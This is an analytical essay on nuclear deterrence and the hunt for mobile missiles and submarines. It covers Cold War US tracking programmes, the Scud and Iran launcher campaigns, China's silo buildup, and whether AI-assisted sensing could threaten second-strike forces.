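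Cameron counts mobile missiles as the only major issue on which the Soviet Union stayed close to its original position. The treaty allowed 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, well above the 618 that the Soviet force carried in 1990. In return, Moscow agreed to keep the missiles in groups of up to ten, each within a home area of five square kilometres. They could disperse into a deployment area of 125,000 square kilometres if Moscow gave notice. Cameron argues that these rules made the missiles easier to track and target. That is clearly true of missiles in their home areas, but a dispersed unit could still have hidden in an area almost the size of Greece.

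### The order to hunt

On 10 July 1985, the year the SS-25 mobile missile entered service, President Reagan ordered the Pentagon to develop "on an urgent basis" a programme for attacking relocatable targets, meaning forces that move in a crisis or war. In the same order, *National Security Decision Directive 178* (NSDD 178), he also asked that the design of the future stealth bomber leave room for that mission. Soviet designers had been working on the SS-25 for eight years by then, so this programme could not have been their reason for building it.

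Long and Green suggest that the timing of the directive was no coincidence. John Douglass, the National Security Council staff member who wrote the requirement, also wanted it to make the Pentagon face a contradiction before deciding where to base its own new missiles. In *ICBM Modernization*, a memorandum of July 1986, he complained that American planners called Soviet mobile missiles almost invulnerable but denied that American ones would be.

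He called the Pentagon's answer "essentially a brush-off report", although a senior defence official assured him that real work was under way. A copy with many deletions is attached to Douglass's *Relocatable Targets*. It describes the existing ability to attack such targets as "limited", with apparently no quick fix. The Air Force planned to send B-52 bombers over known SS-25 operating areas to look for the launchers by eye in daylight. It had also tested sensors against American Pershing II missiles whose crews were practising concealment.

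In *Relocatable Targets*, a later memorandum apparently from 1987, defence secretary Weinberger reported that he had approved a master plan. So far he could point only to "modest steps", with a limited number of bombers and missiles assigned to the task. Budget politics may have influenced these documents, since a department that wants money for a new mission has reason to stress what it lacks. But they were secret papers for the White House, and they are consistent with what officials wrote privately during the START talks.

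The goal was much more ambitious. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes the declassified National Security Agency history, which defines the goal as being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. The Soviet Union had 321 mobile launchers in 1990, so destroying that share would have left between 80 and 160. No open document shows that the United States came close to this goal.

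### Listening, mapping and a stealth drone

Long and Green describe two ways in which intercepted signals could have helped. In the first, several receivers pick up the same transmission, and analysts compare the signals to locate its source. A comparable Navy satellite system, built to find ships, could reportedly narrow the source only to an area several kilometres across. A missile unit's brief messages would have been harder to locate than ships' radars, which transmit steadily. Long and Green think this method alone was probably not enough to track launchers.

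The second method was to read the crews' messages. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and their crews had to coordinate. A scout might report that a road was clear, or a tanker crew might arrange a meeting point. If a unit told headquarters that it had reached a site with a code name, analysts who had already learned which clearing the name referred to would know exactly where the launcher was. This required months or years of listening and the ability to break any encryption.

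Analysts could combine this with photographs. An SS-25 and its launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads and parking places could support their weight. An attacker could use maps of those places to work out where a launcher might go next.

There is little evidence that any of this worked. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid reports that the agency intercepted communications from the forces operating the SS-24 and the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. A Russian officer wrote that intercepted radio signals had given away the positions of the missile trains, but he was citing the Western press, so his account adds little independent support. Long and Green found no comparable report about the SS-25, which made up nine-tenths of the mobile force, but infer that the same techniques would probably have worked against it.

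The United States also paid for a stealthy high-altitude drone, the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System (AARS), which was to circle over Soviet territory and follow the launchers in real time. The drone was very expensive, and the Cold War ended before it was ready. The Pentagon cancelled it, then used some of the technology in a smaller drone, DarkStar, which it cancelled in 1998.

### What a sighting is worth

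A missile fired at a moving launcher has to be aimed at where the launcher might be when the missile lands. By 1988 the Air Force was studying how to change its missiles' targets faster. A student paper at its staff college found that a combination of proposed procedures could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. The Air Force did not field a faster system until the 1990s.

If the attacker does not know where the launcher has gone, it can barrage the whole area the launcher could have reached. Suppose the launcher moves at speed v, a time t passes between the sighting and the explosion, and a warhead destroys any launcher within a distance r. On a single road, the launcher could be up to vt away in either direction, a stretch of 2vt. Each warhead covers 2r of road, so the attacker needs vt/r warheads. In open country, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of area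 π(vt)². Each warhead covers πr², so the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² warheads.

Retargeting takes 12 minutes and the flight about 30, for a total delay of about 42 minutes. The flight time is rounded, and the speed of 40 kilometres an hour and the destructive radius of three kilometres are illustrative assumptions.

| Delay | Distance travelled | Warheads for one road | Warheads for open country |
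|---|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 14 km | 5 | 22 |
| 42 minutes | 28 km | 10 | 88 |
| 84 minutes | 56 km | 19 | 349 |

Doubling the delay doubles the number of warheads needed to cover a road but quadruples the number needed to cover open country. The open-country figures are somewhat too low, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping.

The Pentagon expected SS-25 units to split into groups of three launchers or fewer. In groups of three, the 288 launchers of 1990 would have made 96 targets. If the Americans had sighted every group at once and each had kept to a single road, a barrage would have taken 960 warheads. If the groups had been in open country, it would have taken about 8,400, most of the up to 9,500 warheads that American officials expected START to let them deploy. Real roads have junctions, so the true number would have fallen between the two. If the Americans had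 sighted none of the groups, covering just one deployment area of the size that START allowed would have taken more than 4,400 warheads. One warhead could have destroyed ten missiles at a base of five square kilometres, so much depended on whether they had left before the attack.

### The Scud hunt

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck-mounted launchers. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers but could not confirm destroying any of them. Many analysts took this as proof that mobile missiles are safe from attack.

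Long and Green call the comparison misleading, for five reasons:

- American intelligence had not studied the Scud force for years beforehand, and did not know its hiding places or surveyed launch sites when the war began.
- Iraqi crews used telephone lines and couriers, which gave eavesdroppers little to hear. Long and Green doubt that a government would control nuclear missiles so slowly.
- The coalition attacked with conventional bombs from aircraft, which need a much more exact position than a nuclear warhead does.
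- A Scud and its launcher weighed about 40 tons, against about 105 for an SS-25, so they were easier to move and hide.
- Scuds with conventional warheads could not reach the United States, so commanders took fewer risks than they would have taken against missiles that could destroy American cities.

The point about preparation is persuasive, and the 2006 Lebanon war supports it. Israel failed to stop Hizbollah's short-range rockets, but its air force destroyed most of the longest-range ones on the first day.

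The point about communications is weaker, because a government that fears eavesdroppers can avoid radio, as the Iraqis did. It would give up speed and some control, and its crews would have to stay near telephone lines or meet couriers at agreed places. But a second strike can still deter if it comes hours late, and Long and Green concede that timing may not matter in itself. They argue, however, that a slow response gives the hunters more time to search, and that crews would probably use their radios in peacetime, which would let analysts map their habits before a crisis.

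The Pentagon's plans also resembled the Scud hunt more than Long and Green acknowledge. In 1986 the Air Force planned to send bombers to look for SS-25s by eye, as pilots later looked for Scuds, but Soviet air defences were far stronger than Iraq's. The search for SS-25s also had to be more successful, because each surviving missile carried an 800-kiloton warhead, while a few surviving Scuds could do only limited damage.

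### American tracking from 1991 to 2015

Long and Green consider the RQ-170, a stealth drone whose existence became public in 2009, the most notable of the newer sensors. It does much of what AARS was supposed to do. It flew undetected over Pakistan and Iran, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Reports in 2013 described a larger and stealthier successor. Another programme could reportedly feed false signals into an enemy's air defence network, which would help such drones get through.

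In Iraq, American intelligence began to use a system that combined intercepts from ground stations, aircraft and satellites as they came in. One of its developers said it could locate an insurgent's telephone call to within a city block. Engineers also made ground sensors that can detect passing vehicles, report by satellite in short bursts, and are small enough to disguise as rocks. They made tracking tags that agents might hide on a launcher. It also became possible to retarget submarine-launched missiles quickly.

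Much of this equipment proved effective against insurgents or in countries with limited air defences. Long and Green think that careful routing might get a stealth drone into western and even central China, but they accept that the dense defences near the coast might keep it out. They also do not know whether American agents could tag a missile launcher. An insurgent's telephone call is a much easier target than an encrypted message from a missile crew that expects someone to be listening.

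## What the precedents imply for sensing with AI

The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals about mobile launchers than its analysts can study. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. AI could therefore help the hunters even without new sensors, though only at some steps of the hunt.

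### Steps that AI could change

SOSUS stations listened for steady tones. Machine learning could look for less obvious patterns, such as several faint tones that rise together when a submarine speeds up. It could also combine sonar with data from magnetic detectors, which register the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar, which may pick up a wake on the surface. In 1978 people combined several sources by hand to guide USS Batfish to one Yankee-class submarine. An AI system might do this continuously for a whole fleet.

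The most obvious use of AI against mobile missiles is recognising launchers in photographs. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* describes a 2010s Pentagon project with this aim. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said a machine could learn to look for a vehicle 15 metres long and 4.7 metres wide. AI could also use years of intercepts and images to learn where a unit usually goes and predict its next move.

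Predicting where a launcher will go could help an attacker more than retargeting faster. In the earlier barrage example, the attacker needed 88 warheads to cover one launcher in open country. If AI cut the 12 minutes of retargeting to zero, the attacker would still need 45, because its missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. If AI also correctly predicted which road the launcher would take, seven would be enough.

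### Limits that remain physical

Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a noise from 1,000 kilometres away takes about 11 minutes to arrive. A submarine moving at eight knots covers less than three kilometres in that time, so a patrol aircraft could search the area it might have reached. Detecting faint sounds is harder. With the kind of averaging that SOSUS used, a tone with half the power takes about four times as long to detect, and the submarine may have changed course or speed by then. Better software can extract more information from a recording, but it cannot recover a tone that never reached the microphone.

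Radar hardly penetrates seawater. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, puts more hope in satellites that detect wakes or measure depth with laser pulses. He acknowledges that radar reveals wakes only in certain conditions, and that the laser method needs clear weather and reaches down only about 200 metres. Either method would locate a submarine only temporarily, so he thinks underwater drones would have to trail it.

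On land, the interval between satellite passes limits how closely mobile launchers can be tracked. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, noted in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that commercial networks could photograph the same place several times a day. In a four-hour gap, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres. *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that tracking launchers by radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It also found that the other side could defeat such a system with cheap or existing countermeasures.

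### Finding every submarine at once

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy ten submarines before any of them can fire. It holds a submarine "at risk" when it knows the boat's position well enough to destroy it immediately. If it can do this for each boat with probability 0.9, and the ten chances are independent, it holds all ten at risk with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success against each of ten boats would still miss at least one about 65 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of success against all ten, it would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent against each.

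However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. In every row below, the attacker holds each boat at risk 90 per cent of the time, but the share of time it holds the whole fleet at risk at once ranges from 0 to 90 per cent.

| How the ten chances are linked | Chance of holding all ten |
|---|---|
| There are only enough hunters for nine boats at a time | 0% |
| Independent | 35% |
| A shared system works 80% of the time, giving 0.99 per boat; otherwise 0.54 | 72% |
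| The attacker finds either all ten or none | 90% |

A common breakthrough therefore makes complete success more likely, but it also makes the failures larger. In the third row, an average of 4.6 boats escape whenever the shared system fails. A storm could cause such a failure, and so could a decoy that fools the software everywhere at once. The attacker may not know that the system has failed, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole submarine fleet.

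Missing even one missile submarine could be disastrous. Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts American missile defences at 44 interceptors that each hit 55 per cent of the time, which would stop about 24 warheads.

### Whether a second strike can survive AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, largely because the defender can respond cheaply. It can build decoys, hang netting over roads, jam sensors or play recorded submarine noise through underwater speakers, and little of this requires advanced AI. They cite Tom Stefanick, who criticised the American plans against the bastions in the 1980s and now expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. AI could also help the defender deceive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence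 for Deterrence* summarises RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine".

Better tracking could lead to an arms race. States that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more warheads, scatter their launchers and let junior officers order a launch, which would be expensive and increase the risk of accidents. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also predicts arms races, because adding weapons is one way to offset better tracking.

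The formula from the first section suggests that adding launchers works well against moderate tracking but poorly against near-perfect tracking, unless the attacker runs out of warheads. In the example there, the attacker could locate half the launchers, and 50 extra launchers added about 27 survivors. If the attacker could locate all of them, the same 50 would add only five.

Pimpale thinks a country with a wide lead in AI could overcome the defender's advantage. He argues that hiding works because searching everywhere costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. That country could then afford huge satellite networks and missile defences, while its rival would still pay the old price for each new silo or submarine.

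Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made these free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that much of the price of components also goes to design and testing. That may be true of satellite parts, but welding, materials and launches will still cost money.

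His argument about time is stronger. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could, in two to five years, gain the ability to disarm a rival. The Soviet Union deployed the Delta's missile nine years after approving it, and took eight years to develop the SS-25. A similarly slow defender would have to rely at first on quicker measures such as decoys, dispersal and higher alert.

The defender may also fail to notice the threat in time. Winter-Levy points out that rivals can see new satellites and sensors, but may not know that software has begun to extract more from old data. Moscow learned of its submarines' vulnerability partly from a spy. Without such a source, a state might respond too late, or respond to a capability that does not exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains the nuclear risks that states accept by both technological progress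 and beliefs about that progress.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, two former officials disagreed about how soon submarines will be in danger, though neither cited a trial at sea. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said that Washington could not bet on such large vessels staying hidden over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, did not think the oceans would become transparent soon, but he added that even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

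In 2021, Gottemoeller had given a longer timetable, expecting concealment to fail for all five long-established nuclear powers in 20 to 25 years. She thought it would fail for all of them at roughly the same time because they would compete for the same sensors and software. Every new missile would then be vulnerable as soon as a state deployed it. She hoped this shared problem would lead the five to agree not to target one another's retaliatory forces.

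### How the debate uses the Cold War

Gottemoeller wrote that concealment had so far guaranteed the survival of strategic missiles. That is much truer of American submarines than of Soviet ones. She mentions the US Navy's fear of a Soviet breakthrough but not its own success in tracking Soviet boats. This weakens her expectation that everyone will become vulnerable together, since for about two decades the United States could often find Soviet missile submarines while the Soviet Navy could not find American ones. But the technology eventually spreads. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, questions whether American mobile launchers in the region would survive Chinese surveillance.

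Winter-Levy uses the record more accurately. He cites Long and Green as evidence that, for a period, the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than most people acknowledge, and he correctly mentions the noisy boats and narrow exits. But he also credits them with the view that this tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike, a question on which they took no position.

Pimpale overstates American success when he writes that the United States could track "almost all" Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Admiral Jeremiah's recollections come closest to supporting him, but some boats still reached the open ocean undetected.

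### Launcher hunting in Iran

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 was a better test of Long and Green's views than the Scud hunt, because Israel had prepared for years and had smuggled drones into Iran, as *Is the Hunt Back On?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later ones only tens. CSIS cites an Israeli claim that 120 launchers were destroyed, a third of Iran's force. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) reports Israeli claims that more than half and about two-thirds were destroyed. Atashjameh expected the losses to be temporary, because Iran builds many of its launchers from commercial trucks.

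The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By 6 March the Israeli military estimated that it had put over 60 per cent of Iran's missile launchers out of action (Shoval, 2026, *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out*). On 11 March The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reported that about 160 of some 500 still worked. Israeli officials expected to destroy up to 95 per cent of Iran's capacity to fire at Israel within days. But two days later The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the total had hardly changed after another week of bombing.

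In early April, after a month of strikes, American intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact. The Soufan Center (2026) reported that Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20 to 25 per cent. Part of the gap came from launchers trapped underground, which Israel did not count as operational, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. A CNN report carried by the local station KQ2 said Iranian crews had also had success firing and then moving before anyone could track them.

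The number of missiles is just as uncertain. In late March, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*, reported that beyond the confirmed third, another third was probably damaged or buried. In May, FDD, an institute that favours further strikes, estimated in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) that Iran had lost a third to a half of its missiles and about half its launchers. In November, Ben Ari (2026), in Ynet's Hebrew edition, cited an American estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, puts that pre-war stock at anywhere from 2,500 to 6,000.

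A non-nuclear campaign can show how well modern forces find launchers, how quickly crews adapt, and how reliably the attacker can count what is left. The attackers in Iran did better than those in 1991 but fell far short of what a disarming strike would require. Destroying 95 per cent of 500 launchers would have left 25. By the American estimate, about 250 remained, even though the attackers had weeks to search and had destroyed most of Iran's air defences. An attacker using nuclear warheads would not have needed such exact positions, but would have had to find nearly every launcher before the first one fired. These estimates do not separate AI's contribution from that of aircraft, agents and ordinary intelligence work.

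Other states have reason to learn from the campaign. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) expects North Korea to respond with more mobile launchers and decoys, many small bunkers, and earlier dispersal in a crisis. But the campaign cannot be the original reason North Korea wants more launchers, because it has wanted them since at least January 2024.

### China's buildup as a test

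The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had slightly more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in the journal *International Security* in 2023 that fear of the United States was an important cause of this buildup. They found that Chinese strategists worried that American missile defences and precision weapons threatened China's ability to retaliate, and that the United States had become more willing to use nuclear weapons.

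CSIS also finds that Chinese writers fear for their country's retaliatory force, and its calculations suggest that the fear is reasonable. Using Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang's 2020 model, it estimates that no Chinese silo missile would survive an American nuclear strike today, and at most two or three would in 2035. If the mobile force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend on assumed detection rates and accuracies, and the silo figures assume that China does not launch on warning.

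China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol at all times. CSIS describes the class as about 100 times noisier than American and Russian boats. In a crisis, the Chinese submarines would probably have to stay in protected waters near China, from which even their newest missile cannot reach most of the United States. The Soviet Union solved this problem by giving its Delta submarines a longer-range missile. Because China has only one boat at sea in peacetime, it also lacks the protection that a larger fleet has in the ten-submarine calculation.

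The form of China's buildup is only partly consistent with a fear that its nuclear forces will be found. China is adding about 350 silos, and private researchers have found its silo fields in commercial satellite pictures. A state worried mainly about tracking would probably invest in quieter submarines, decoys and more frequent dispersal, yet China still keeps its mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime. The timing also counts against AI as an explanation, because the new silo fields became public in 2021, before the Iran campaigns and today's AI models.

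Silos make more sense as an answer to counterforce in general, because they force an attacker to use up warheads and their missiles can fire quickly if a warning arrives in time. China had only three early-warning satellites when CSIS made its assessment, so a much larger warning system would be good evidence that Beijing intends to launch before an attack lands. The growth so far is consistent with Green's forecast, but other analysts think Beijing wants great-power status or even nuclear superiority, and silos would serve those aims too.

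### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SALT had likewise kept the number of Soviet launchers nearly constant while Moscow improved their protection. Without a ceiling, the same fear that launchers would not survive an attack could lead more directly to larger forces.

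Law and production still place some limits on nuclear arsenals. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, which rules out one of the fast-arriving weapons that Pimpale considers. Vaddi does not think the United States could simply double its arsenal, because new warheads are expensive and slow to make.

The end of the cap could also affect China, which the treaty never covered. Washington would need 700 warheads to aim two at each of 350 new Chinese silos. CSIS assumes the United States would keep half its deployed force in reserve against Russia. Under New START, that would have left 775 warheads for China, so only about 75 would have remained for other targets there, including the mobile missiles. The United States may now deploy more warheads, and if it does, China will need more silos to absorb the same share of an attack.
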